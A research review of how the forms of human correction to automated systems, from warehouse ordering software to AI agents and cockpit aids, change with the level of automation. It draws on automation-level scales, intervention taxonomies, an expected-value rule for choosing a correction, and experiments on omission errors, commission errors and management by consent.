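# How the form of human corrections to automated systems changes with the level of automation

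## Levels of automation and forms of correction

A correction is any human act that changes, replaces, stops or undoes what an automated system proposed or did. For example, a warehouse clerk changes the quantity on an order drafted by software, a driver takes the wheel back from a parking assistant, or a programmer tells an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out the steps of a task itself) to redo a step. The level of automation is how much of a task the system decides and carries out without a person. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have graded systems by level since the 1970s.

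Corrections take different forms at different levels of automation, for two possible reasons. People may behave differently when a system does more of the work, for example by checking less or losing track of the task. Or they may be as alert as before but have different ways to correct the system. The two explanations call for different remedies, and counting corrections is not enough to tell them apart.

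### One order at four levels

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a warehouse system in which an AI component decides that a product needs reordering. He argues that a person must be able to adjust the order's timing or quantity before it goes out. Suppose the product is screws, and the right order this week is 250 boxes because a large customer has closed for the holidays. The forecasting software has no record of the closure and calculates 400.

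If the clerk does the job by hand, there is no automated output for her to correct. She looks at the shelves and the sales figures and types 250. If she types 400 first and then changes it, she is correcting her own work.

When the software only suggests a quantity, it displays its forecast of 400 beside an empty field, and the clerk corrects it by typing 250. She doesn't press a button to reject the forecast, so the only evidence of the correction is the difference between the two numbers, provided that the software stores both.

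In approval mode, which the literature also calls management by consent, the system acts only after a person consents. The software fills in the whole order and waits for the clerk, so no screws arrive if she does nothing. How she can correct the quantity of 400 depends on the screen. If the quantity field is editable, she changes it to 250 and approves the rest. If the screen has only approve and reject buttons, she has to reject the whole order and write another one somewhere else.

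In veto mode, or management by exception, the system acts unless a person objects in time. If the clerk does nothing, the software orders 400 boxes at five o'clock. To prevent this, she has to notice the error and object before five. After that, she can only undo the order by phoning the supplier or sending 150 boxes back.

The clerk knows the same thing and wants the same 250 boxes in every version, but a researcher reading the records would find a changed number in one, a rejection in another, and perhaps nothing in the last, because the phone call isn't logged.

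### The scales

The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. At level 7 it informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if she asks, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores her.

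Most later authors reproduce this short list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table and found that the short list omits a good deal of it. The original title restricts the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". A stock order has several such steps (forecasting demand, choosing a supplier, booking transport), and the same software may be at level 10 for one of them and level 5 for another. The original also breaks each level into functions such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues point out that stopping is not among these functions, although the description of veto mode has the computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop it. Their list of the functions also has none for changing part of a proposal, so the scale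 leaves out at least two forms of correction.

They also doubt that the levels form an order. A computer that only fetches options looks less autonomous than one that selects among them, but it may have more power over the choice if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. The clerk at level 3 who sees three suppliers out of ten cannot correct the choice to a fourth, though she can at level 5 if the supplier field is open. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), found a different problem, a gap between levels 6 and 7, and added a level 6.5 to fill it. A system that announces an action and carries it out at once, leaving no time to object, would belong at about that level.

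The 1978 levels concern the choice and execution of an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extends this to four stages of information processing, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the warehouse, scanners may count the stock automatically while the clerk still sets the order quantity herself. The stage matters for correction because an error can enter at any of the four. If the scanner miscounted the shelf, the clerk can fix the count and let the forecast recompute, or she can change only the final number. The order is the same either way, but only fixing the count also corrects next week's forecast.

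*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) applies the same idea to AI that helps people make decisions, and treats the levels as points on a spectrum. It describes a moderate level at which the AI presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any. A person who distrusts such a system has no recommendation to override, so she can correct it only by mentally giving its evidence less weight.

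*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role that remains for the user and is unusually specific about what the user can do when something goes wrong. Its running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- With the user as operator (L1), the agent suggests search queries or code, and acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion.
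- With the user as collaborator (L2), she edits the agent's plan directly, changes its contributions to a shared document, and can take over its work at any time.
- With the user as consultant (L3), she may have no way to take control or to edit the output freely. She can pause the agent, ask for changes in a message and have it rerun steps.
- With the user as approver (L4), she hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or an action that needs her consent. The agent proposes a format for the report, say, and offers alternatives if she rejects it.
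- With the user as observer (L5), she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the labels describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles but describes the L5 user as able only to monitor, omitting the off-switch that the original scale includes.

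A more awkward problem with using these levels to study correction is that the available forms, meaning the kinds of correction that an interface or rule permits, can be part of a level's definition. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still run at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. In their scheme, an L3 agent with a takeover button and a freely editable document looks much like an L2 agent. It therefore follows from the definitions, without any observation of users, that they take control less often at L3 than at L2. Levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale are also defined this way, by consent and veto respectively. Observing users can still show how they use the forms they have, and whether they would use others if they had them.

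Levels of automation describe system designs. They are useful for identifying what two systems have in common, but they are much weaker as a theory of what people will do, so they should not be expected to predict how people will correct a system. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agreed with much of Kaber's critique of research on the levels, including his suggestion that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

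### The forms and where each is possible

People can correct an output in four ways. A direct edit changes part of the output by hand and keeps the rest. An override replaces the system's decision or value with the person's own. A rejection discards the output without replacing it. A redo request tells the system to produce the output again, with or without instructions. When the clerk changes the quantity on a finished order from 400 to 250, the change is a direct edit if the researcher counts orders and an override if the researcher counts quantities.

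Two other forms of correction apply while the system is acting. An interruption stops the system, and in a takeover the person resumes manual control of the task. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction between traded and shared control, which is relevant to both forms, to Sheridan and Verplank. Under traded control, either the person or the machine has the task, so a takeover happens at a definite moment. Under shared control, both work on the task at once, and a driver who pushes a little harder on the wheel corrects the machine by degrees.

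The remaining two forms change the output indirectly. A settings change alters a rule, threshold or target so that the system behaves differently. A workaround feeds the system false or altered inputs to get a different output, as when the clerk enters 150 boxes of screws that are not on the shelf so that the software will order fewer.

Two of the largest bodies of research use "override" in a different sense from this report. In clinical studies, it means dismissing a warning, as when software flags a drug interaction and the doctor prescribes the drug anyway. This is closer to a rejection, because the doctor made her decision before the warning and keeps it. In aviation, an override often means pressing against a controller hard enough to overcome the autopilot, which may last a second and may be unintentional.

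The table shows which forms of correction are possible at each level, based on the definitions. "If offered" means that a system at that level may or may not offer the form. Work by hand has no column because it produces no automated output to correct.

| Form | Suggestion (level 4) | Approval mode (level 5) | Veto mode (level 6) | Acts without asking (levels 7–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | yes | if offered | if offered, before the deadline | afterwards, on the result |
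| Override | yes | if offered | if offered, before the deadline | afterwards, if the act is reversible |
| Rejection | yes | yes | yes, before the deadline | afterwards, if the act is reversible |
| Redo request | if offered | if offered | if offered | if offered |
| Interruption | no, the system is not acting | if offered, once the action runs | if offered, once the action runs | if offered |
| Takeover | no, the person has the task | if offered | if offered | if offered |
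| Settings change | if offered | if offered | if offered | if offered |
| Workaround | if the person controls an input | if the person controls an input | if the person controls an input | if the person controls an input |

Under a strict reading of level 10, the last column excludes forms of correction that require the system to respond while it acts. An off-switch like the one Feng and colleagues keep at L5 already relaxes that reading.

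Most of the cells in the table depend on the designer. Approval mode (level 5) guarantees only that people can reject a proposed order. A screen with just two buttons, approve and reject, is level 5, and so is one where the order is fully editable. Researchers who vary the level of automation in an experiment, as one team did with three versions of exam registration, therefore have to decide what to put in the "if offered" cells, and may compare two interfaces while believing they are comparing two levels. Workarounds are the only form of correction that no designer has to offer. People can use them wherever they control an input, and the system processes them like any other data.

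### Herrmann's ranking of interventions

Herrmann starts with the correction and examines what it requires of the person. He defines an intervention as a temporary change that ends after a certain time or event, when the automated system resumes as before. His taxonomy has two rows of six levels each, one for continuous control, such as driving or heating a house, and one for decisions about separate cases, such as insurance claims or stock orders.

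At level 1 the person stops the system and later lets it resume. A driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed, or a manager holds back one order until a storm is over. At level 2 the person takes detailed control for a while or modifies the decision in the current case, as the clerk did in changing 400 to 250. At level 3 she changes data, a threshold or a rule so that the system reaches a different result this time. At level 4 she makes the same kinds of change to see what they do. At level 5 the change applies to a future period or to certain types of future case, so feedback comes late. At level 6 the change affects several interdependent processes, and she has to consider side effects.

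These six levels rank interventions by mental effort, which is independent of the level of automation. For example, a person can reject an output, the least demanding act in the case row, in either approval mode or veto mode, and she can change a threshold in a system that only makes suggestions. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they need, based on action regulation theory, a psychological account of work that distinguishes setting goals, planning, monitoring and processing feedback. He says he derived the levels by analysis and did not test them. The boundaries between levels look unclear, since a short command such as "slow down" is level 2, while reducing speed through a scenic landscape is level 3.

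The taxonomy is most useful for the distinctions it forces. One of Herrmann's cases is a plant operator who receives an alert that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare ready and ignores the alert on purpose, to see whether the pump lasts. A log would record a rejection, and a researcher would probably read it as a judgement that the alert was wrong. In fact she has no settled view and is running a test. In another case, a driver wants the parking assistant to keep clear of the ground around a tree, so she stands in front of the tree and lets the sensors register an obstacle. Herrmann counts this as an intervention. By the definitions above it is also a workaround, since she alters the input to get a different output, and nothing about it is improper. (His own use of "workaround" is wider, and covers any unplanned or forbidden way of getting a task done around a system.)

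He also separates an intervention from an emergency stop and from a reconfiguration. Some truck drivers switch off a brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid this. In his example of an office coffee machine, turning the knob for more water is an intervention if it changes only one cup, and a reconfiguration if the new amount stays for everybody. "Settings change" covers both here, so it matters in each study how long the change lasted and whom it affected.

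### Five things to measure

"People corrected the system less" can mean at least five things. The simplest measure is whether the clerk changed the order at all. A second is the number of corrections, which can be misleading when the form of correction changes. Suppose the clerk cuts the forecast by hand every week for a year, then finds the setting that lowers it for the whole product line. Her count falls from 52 a year to one, but she has more influence over the orders than before. Herrmann recommends this switch when the same intervention keeps recurring, so a falling count may be a sign that oversight works.

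The size of a correction is easy to state for a quantity (changing 400 boxes to 250 is a cut of 150, or 37.5 per cent) but hard to state for most other outputs. For example, deleting one line from an AI agent's plan is a small edit, but it may remove hours of the agent's later work. The timing of a correction matters separately from its size. In veto mode, an objection made in time takes one click, but one made ten minutes later can mean sending a lorry back to the supplier. With an agent, the same objection takes far less effort to address at the planning stage than after the report is finished.

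The last measure is whether the correction was right. Judging this requires a standard independent of both the person and the system, since the clerk's 250 may itself be wrong. Sometimes no such standard is available. For example, an operator who acts on the alert and replaces the pump never learns whether the old one would have failed.

Studies of deployed systems often have data only on the correction rate, the share of outputs that people changed. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that people correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they change, the correction rate is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A low rate can mean that the system makes few errors, that people miss its errors, or that they can't correct the errors they notice. For example, three warehouses that each process 1,000 orders, with no needless changes (*f* = 0), could all have a correction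 rate of 2 per cent. In the first, 20 orders are wrong and the clerk fixes all 20. In the second, 200 are wrong and an inattentive clerk fixes 20. In the third, 200 are wrong and the clerk notices them all, but the software lets her amend only urgent orders, and only 20 of the wrong orders are urgent.

The first warehouse has good output, the second has poor checking, and the third has no adequate means of correction. A legal duty to let people correct a system would affect the third warehouse but not the second. To tell the first from the other two, a researcher needs to know how many outputs were wrong, either from an independent audit or from seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to see whether people correct them. Seeded errors will not distinguish the second warehouse from the third, because most of them go uncorrected in both. To distinguish those two, the researcher has to check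 what the clerk's screen allowed her to do.

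## Why the level of automation might change how people correct it

There are four possible reasons why corrections change with the level of automation, and all four can apply to the same system. The interface, such as a clerk's screen, may allow only certain forms of correction. Some forms may take more effort than others. People who monitor a system may notice fewer of its errors than people who do the work. People may also leave a finished action alone simply because it is finished.

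### Different buttons and different costs

If people correct automated systems differently at different levels of automation because the interface offers them different options, their corrections should depend on those options and not on the level itself. A clerk who edits order quantities in approval mode would start rejecting whole orders if a new screen let her only approve or reject them, and would go back to editing if the quantity field returned. If veto mode also had an editable field, she should use it about as often as she did in approval mode. Workarounds should become more common wherever a designer removes the option to edit.

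Even when every form of correction remains available, the level of automation can change how much effort each one takes. A system that does more of a task usually produces longer or more complicated output. Finding the faulty part and fixing whatever depends on it then takes longer, while typing a request for another version takes about as long as before. If effort explains the choice, people should move from direct edits to redo requests as outputs grow, and move back if editing becomes faster.

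Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, measured the time and clicks needed to correct software that estimates the nutrients in a meal from a photograph. Changing one food in such a record also changes the portion, weight and nutrients linked to it. Thirty people corrected planted errors in two ways, first by searching a food database and editing the fields, then by indicating what was wrong and having the AI regenerate the record. Regeneration took an average of 251 seconds and 21 clicks, compared with 318 seconds and 44 clicks for manual editing. The researchers told participants what was in each meal, so differences in noticing errors explain little of the gap. Some of it may come from practice, because everyone did the manual version first. The researchers also assigned the method, so the experiment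 doesn't show which one people would choose.

### Monitoring and the ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of what happens to people who watch a process instead of running it. It mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include handling emergencies.

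Several things make errors harder to notice for a person who only monitors a system. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants require operators to keep a written log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until the process is already out of control. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

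A monitor who notices a fault still has to correct it. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who has to act at once doesn't have that feel. She is also out of practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After enough time as a monitor, the experienced operator becomes inexperienced again, and when the process starts to swing she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own handling is the cause. She also tends to take over when something unusual is happening and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

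Human factors researchers call these out-of-the-loop problems. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to reduce them by keeping the operator involved, which preserves her situation awareness (her grasp of what is going on). In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded, much as Bainbridge did, that as automation becomes more robust, people are less aware of their situation and less likely to take over when they need to.

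So people should miss more errors at higher levels of automation, even when the controls are identical. The next section covers a relevant meta-analysis of performance after automation failures. The form of correction should probably change too. To edit a value, people need to know roughly what it should be, but they can stop a system, reject its output or ask for another version if they only suspect a problem. If monitoring weakens their knowledge of the task, they should correct the system less often and rely more on these cruder corrections.

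### Finished actions as defaults

A default is the outcome that occurs unless somebody changes it. In veto mode the default is an order for 400 boxes of screws, and in approval mode it is no order. If defaults influence choices in themselves, the clerk will let the 400 go through more often in veto mode than in approval mode, even when she has seen the mistake and could fix it with one click. She may treat a completed order as a decision somebody has already made, or feel that only changing it requires a reason.

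The explanation based on defaults adds to the cost explanation only where undoing an action is as easy as amending it beforehand. Phoning a supplier to cancel a delivery is expensive, which is enough to explain why people avoid it. The effect of defaults is also easy to confuse with poor monitoring, because an order that a clerk deliberately left alone looks the same in the records as one she never opened.

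### An expected-value rule

A single calculation can combine the chance of an error with the burden of correcting it. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked it out for the reverse decision, when software should step in to help a person. His program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. There were four possible outcomes, because the program could act or not and the user could want help or not, and each had a value to the user. Weighting these values by the probability gives one expected value for acting and another for doing nothing. LookOut should act only when the probability is above the threshold at which the two are equal. If wanted help brings a benefit *B* and unwanted help does harm *C*, the threshold is *C*/(*B* + *C*).

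Horvitz added the option of asking the user first. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want the action, asking is worth less than simply doing it. This creates two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation uses how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. According to Vu and colleagues' summary, automation may be the better choice when time is critical, and a person may be better in most other cases.

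The same reasoning works from the user's side. For each available form of correction, she calculates

*p* × *L* × *r* − *c*

where *p* is her belief that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if the error stands, *r* the share of that loss the correction recovers, and *c* what the correction costs her. She chooses the form with the highest score and accepts the output if no form scores above zero. A form is worth using only when *p* is above *c*/(*L* × *r*), which is Horvitz's threshold with "the output is wrong" in place of "the user wants help".

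Suppose a clerk uses software to write either a short message to a supplier or a long stock plan. In both cases she puts the chance of an error at 0.3, and an error would take up 20 minutes of her time later. These figures are invented.

| Correction | *r* | Cost, short output | Score, short output | Cost, long output | Score, long output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
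| Redo request | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Doing it by hand | 1 | 4 | 2 | 20 | −14 |

The user edits the short message but asks for the long plan to be redone. Finding and fixing the faulty line in the plan would take her five minutes, and writing the plan herself would take as much time as she could lose to the error. She therefore chooses the redo, although it recovers only 60 per cent of the loss. She has the same buttons and the same suspicion in both cases, so the difference in editing time is enough to change the form of her correction.

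If *p* falls to 0.05, the expected loss is one minute. No form of correction scores above zero (the short edit scores exactly zero), so she accepts both outputs. A system that improves as it takes on more work can therefore receive fewer corrections without anyone becoming careless.

The long plan has two thresholds, like Horvitz's program. The clerk should accept it when *p* is below about 0.08, ask for another version when *p* is between 0.08 and 0.5, and edit it when *p* is higher. Asking for another version therefore suits a vague suspicion. Once she has found the error, *p* is 1 and editing is better by at least 4 minutes (11 against 15). The result also depends on her not reading the new version very closely. If rereading adds more than 1.6 minutes, editing is better even at *p* = 0.3.

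Trinh, To and Le (2026), in *OmniScribble*, observed people making this kind of choice. Their software animates sketches. It proposes which pen strokes belong to which object and then how each object should move, and the user can accept, edit or regenerate each proposal. Eight participants accepted 27 of 32 proposals without correction. In interviews they said that they edited small local errors, such as a stroke assigned to the wrong object, and regenerated when the whole motion was off, for instance when it ran backwards. They left some flaws alone because fixing them wasn't worth the wait. Trinh and colleagues explain these choices by the expected value of a correction. The choices fit the rule well, but participants corrected only five proposals. They regenerated three of the five, and all three needed a second correction, so *r* for a redo request can be well below 1.

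### Where the rule fails

The clerk may not have a good estimate of *p*. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Respondents who were very or extremely concerned about generative AI had about four and a half times the odds of believing that it often makes mistakes, compared with those who were not concerned. Whether they used it made no clear difference. The survey measured beliefs about AI in general, and people may judge a particular output more accurately, but the results suggest that estimates of *p* often start from people's attitudes to AI rather than their experience of its errors.

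She can improve her estimate by checking, but checking takes effort too. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The rule also assumes that a needless correction only wastes *c*, but it can spoil an output that was right. Some of Trinh and colleagues' participants edited by hand because regeneration might have overwritten the parts they liked.

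People may value control for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. On the figures above, writing the long plan by hand would be better than requesting a redo only if control were worth almost 17 minutes to the clerk. A bored operator whose standing at work depends on her skill might value control that much. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people felt they contributed too little when the automation was far better than they were, and suggest that such people may intervene more often than necessary. People's preference for algorithms they can modify, discussed in a later section, may have a similar source.

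A 1972 remark by Sinaiko, which Bainbridge quotes, is harder to reconcile with the rule. Operators left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A busy person's time is worth more, so a higher *c* should have led to fewer overrides. The rule could still hold if the operators trusted the computer less under pressure (a higher *p*) or had more to lose from its errors (a higher *L*). But unless someone measures *p* and *L* separately, the rule can fit almost any behaviour.

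The rule also omits blame. The clerk can blame the software if she accepts a wrong order, but not if she changes a correct one. If she expects the blame for changing a short output that was right to be as bad for her as losing more than about seven minutes, editing is no longer better for her than accepting. This is conjecture, but Vu and colleagues report that people tend to blame the technology for failures and overlook their own responsibility, and more so at higher degrees of automation. If so, the clerk could feel less of a loss from an uncorrected error as the level of automation rises, while the loss to the warehouse stays the same.

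### Telling the explanations apart

To test whether corrections change because of the forms the interface offers or because of something else about the level of automation, a researcher has to vary the forms and the level independently. This takes at least four groups, with approval mode and veto mode each tested with and without an editable field. If the available forms explain the change, the two groups with the field will correct the system in similar ways, and so will the two without it.

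Researchers could test whether effort explains the change by keeping the same buttons and varying the effort, for example by adding three clicks to every edit or putting the same seeded error in a longer output. If effort is the explanation, people should switch to another form of correction while noticing just as many errors. Asking them how likely they think an error is, before they choose, would also test the rule itself. Someone who reports a *p* well above the threshold and still accepts the output has a reason that the rule leaves out.

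To measure whether people notice errors, the researcher needs evidence other than their corrections. She can ask after each output whether anything was wrong, or record whether the person opened the relevant field. If people at the higher level can't name the errors they left in place, they missed them. Otherwise, the cause lies in the buttons, the effort of correcting or the default. But noticing may itself depend on the buttons, because a clerk who can't change an order has little reason to read it. Poor noticing in veto mode is therefore evidence about the level only if people in both modes could have acted on what they saw.

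Testing the default explanation requires the smallest change. Both groups see the same order and can change it with the same click, free of charge, until midnight. The screen labels the order "awaiting dispatch" for one group and "placed" for the other. If the second group leaves more errors uncorrected even though its members can identify them, then the available forms of correction, their cost and a failure to notice errors will not explain the difference.

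## Experiments that change the level of automation

Researchers can run experiments that keep the task the same and change how much of it the software does. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026) is the most direct test of whether this changes the form of people's corrections, and it logged the clicks of 160 people as they registered for exams. It is a master's project without peer review, so its numbers need more checking than usual. In most of the other experiments below, the automation made mistakes and the researchers measured how well people coped. Those experiments provide much more evidence on whether people correct a system than on how they do it.

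### Registering for exams in three modes

Participants used a website that Qasemzadeh built. They chose a semester and an exam period, then put together a set of exams that obeyed the registration rules. In manual mode, the website only checked their set. In assistance mode, it suggested a set, which people could edit, override or reject. In execution mode, it chose the set, and people could accept it, skip it or ask for another. Qasemzadeh assigned participants to the modes at random.

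| | Manual (53 people) | Assistance (54) | Execution (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with any intervention | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Mean interventions per session | 8.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Sessions with a direct edit | 92% | 94% | not available |
| Sessions with an override | 0% | 81% | 89% |
| Sessions with a rejection | 0% | 35% | 23% |
| Sessions abandoned | 45% | 33% | 17% |

Qasemzadeh concludes that greater autonomy made interventions less frequent and shifted them from direct edits towards overrides and rejections. Most of that shift comes from how the website worked.

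In manual mode, the log counted an intervention whenever people picked an exam from the list, even though this was a normal part of the task. The fall in mean interventions from 8.7 to 5.1 therefore mainly shows that the software saved people some clicking.

The zeros also come from the design. The manual group had no suggestions to override or reject, and execution mode had no editable fields. Qasemzadeh acknowledges both points but still tests overrides and rejections across all three modes, and finds significant differences (*p* < 0.001 for each). Because the manual group could only score zero, these tests would have been significant even if people in the other two groups had behaved identically.

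The way the study classified clicks is another problem. In execution mode, the log contained events labelled as field edits when people had only used the semester menu or changed the state of the screen. Qasemzadeh removed these events from the direct edits, but under the study's definitions they still count towards the 91 per cent and the mean of 4.2. The median number of interventions in this mode was 3 and the interquartile range was 0, which means that at least half of the group made exactly three. People who were correcting choices they disliked would have varied more, so three is probably the number of clicks needed to get through the page. The assistance group also had to choose a semester, so menu clicks may account for some of its 94 per cent.

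The only fair comparison is between assistance and execution, because people in both modes had an automated output to correct. Qasemzadeh doesn't compare these two groups separately for each form, but the percentages and group sizes are enough to rebuild the counts. About 19 of 54 people rejected a suggestion in assistance mode and about 12 of 53 in execution mode, which makes 31 of 107, or 29 per cent, overall. If the true rate were 29 per cent in both modes, the difference between two groups of this size would have a standard error of

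√(0.29 × 0.71 × (1/54 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.088

The observed difference in rejections is 0.126, and dividing it by the standard error gives a *z* of about 1.4. For overrides, the counts are about 44 of 54 and 47 of 53, and *z* is about 1.0. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which requires a *z* of about 2. But the groups are too small to rule out a real change, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall in rejections of 30 percentage points to a rise of 4.

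Even these two rows are not directly comparable. People in assistance mode could reject a suggestion outright, while people in execution mode skipped it or asked for another, which is closer to a redo request. The overrides in execution mode include an event called "manual_edit_request". People presumably triggered it when they wanted to change the exams by hand, which that mode didn't allow. Qasemzadeh doesn't report how many of these requests there were, though the count would be the study's best evidence that people still want to edit after the editing field is removed.

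If people who lost the editable field had switched to the other forms, overrides and rejections would both have been more common in execution mode. Overrides were slightly more common, but rejections were slightly less common. This is weak evidence against switching, because 81 per cent of the assistance group already made an override, so the rate had little room to rise. The study also reports no seeded errors, so it is unclear whether people were fixing bad suggestions or just preferred a different exam.

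### Omission and commission errors

Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier and others to test whether people notice fewer errors when a system does more. They planted errors in a simple flight simulation, as she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory evidence.

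In the first study, 80 students flew eight trials of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a coloured button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

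People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Skitka counted a miss only when someone did not respond at all. Both groups had the same gauges and buttons, and pressing a button took the same effort. In both groups, a gauge also returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody did anything. The most likely explanation is therefore that people with the aid noticed fewer of the events. This is some of the clearest evidence that automation can reduce corrections without changing how people can make them.

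Wrong instructions were an even bigger problem. On average, people followed 3.92 of the six, although the gauge or map on the same screen contradicted the instructions. Of the 39 people in this analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none.

Overall, people with the aid still gave about five more correct responses than people without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they gave about 83 correct responses, compared with about 72 for people without it. On the 12 events where it failed, they gave about six fewer. If people's behavior stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five, but they would probably start checking it more before then.

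Participants underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated afterwards that it had announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. In the expected-value rule from the previous section, this corresponds to a *p* that was too high, which should have made them check more than they needed to. They may have formed this opinion only after catching some of the aid's errors. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds (the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.66).

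Skitka's second study tested several remedies on 144 students, all of whom had the aid. Some worked alone, and others had a co-pilot who also watched for events. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the co-pilot nor the prompt made a difference, and telling people in training that they must verify each instruction did not reliably help. Only training that explained omission and commission errors helped. People who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

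These students could correct the aid only by following the gauges and the map instead of the message. The studies measure how often they did so, and could not have detected a change in the form of their corrections.

### Pilots with advice, consent and vetoes

Skitka's first study compared having an aid with having none. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two kinds of aid for pilots whose aircraft was icing up. A status display describes the icing, and a command display shows the pilot how to respond. In the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a status display automates the analysis, and a command display also automates the decision. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display, and nine had neither.

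Both displays helped pilots deal with the icing when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, especially with command displays and unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder suggest using status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Status displays may do less harm because the pilot still has to choose an action, and while choosing may notice that the description doesn't match how the aircraft is behaving. The groups were small, though, and the scores show only how well pilots handled the icing, so a pilot who ignored bad advice from the start could score about the same as one who followed it briefly before reversing.

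*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether approval mode helps pilots catch the automation's mistakes. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). In every descent, either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially when they were short of time, and so did not stop the action.

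The pilots were worst at detecting problems in how the automation carried out the clearance. Olson's doctoral thesis on the same question, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports the same pattern. This makes sense if a pilot can notice an impossible instruction by reading it, but has to work out what the flight computers are about to do to notice a bad implementation.

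Approval mode always lets people reject an action, so these pilots had the form of correction they needed but often didn't know they needed it. Every descent was in approval mode, so the experiment doesn't show whether veto mode would have been worse.

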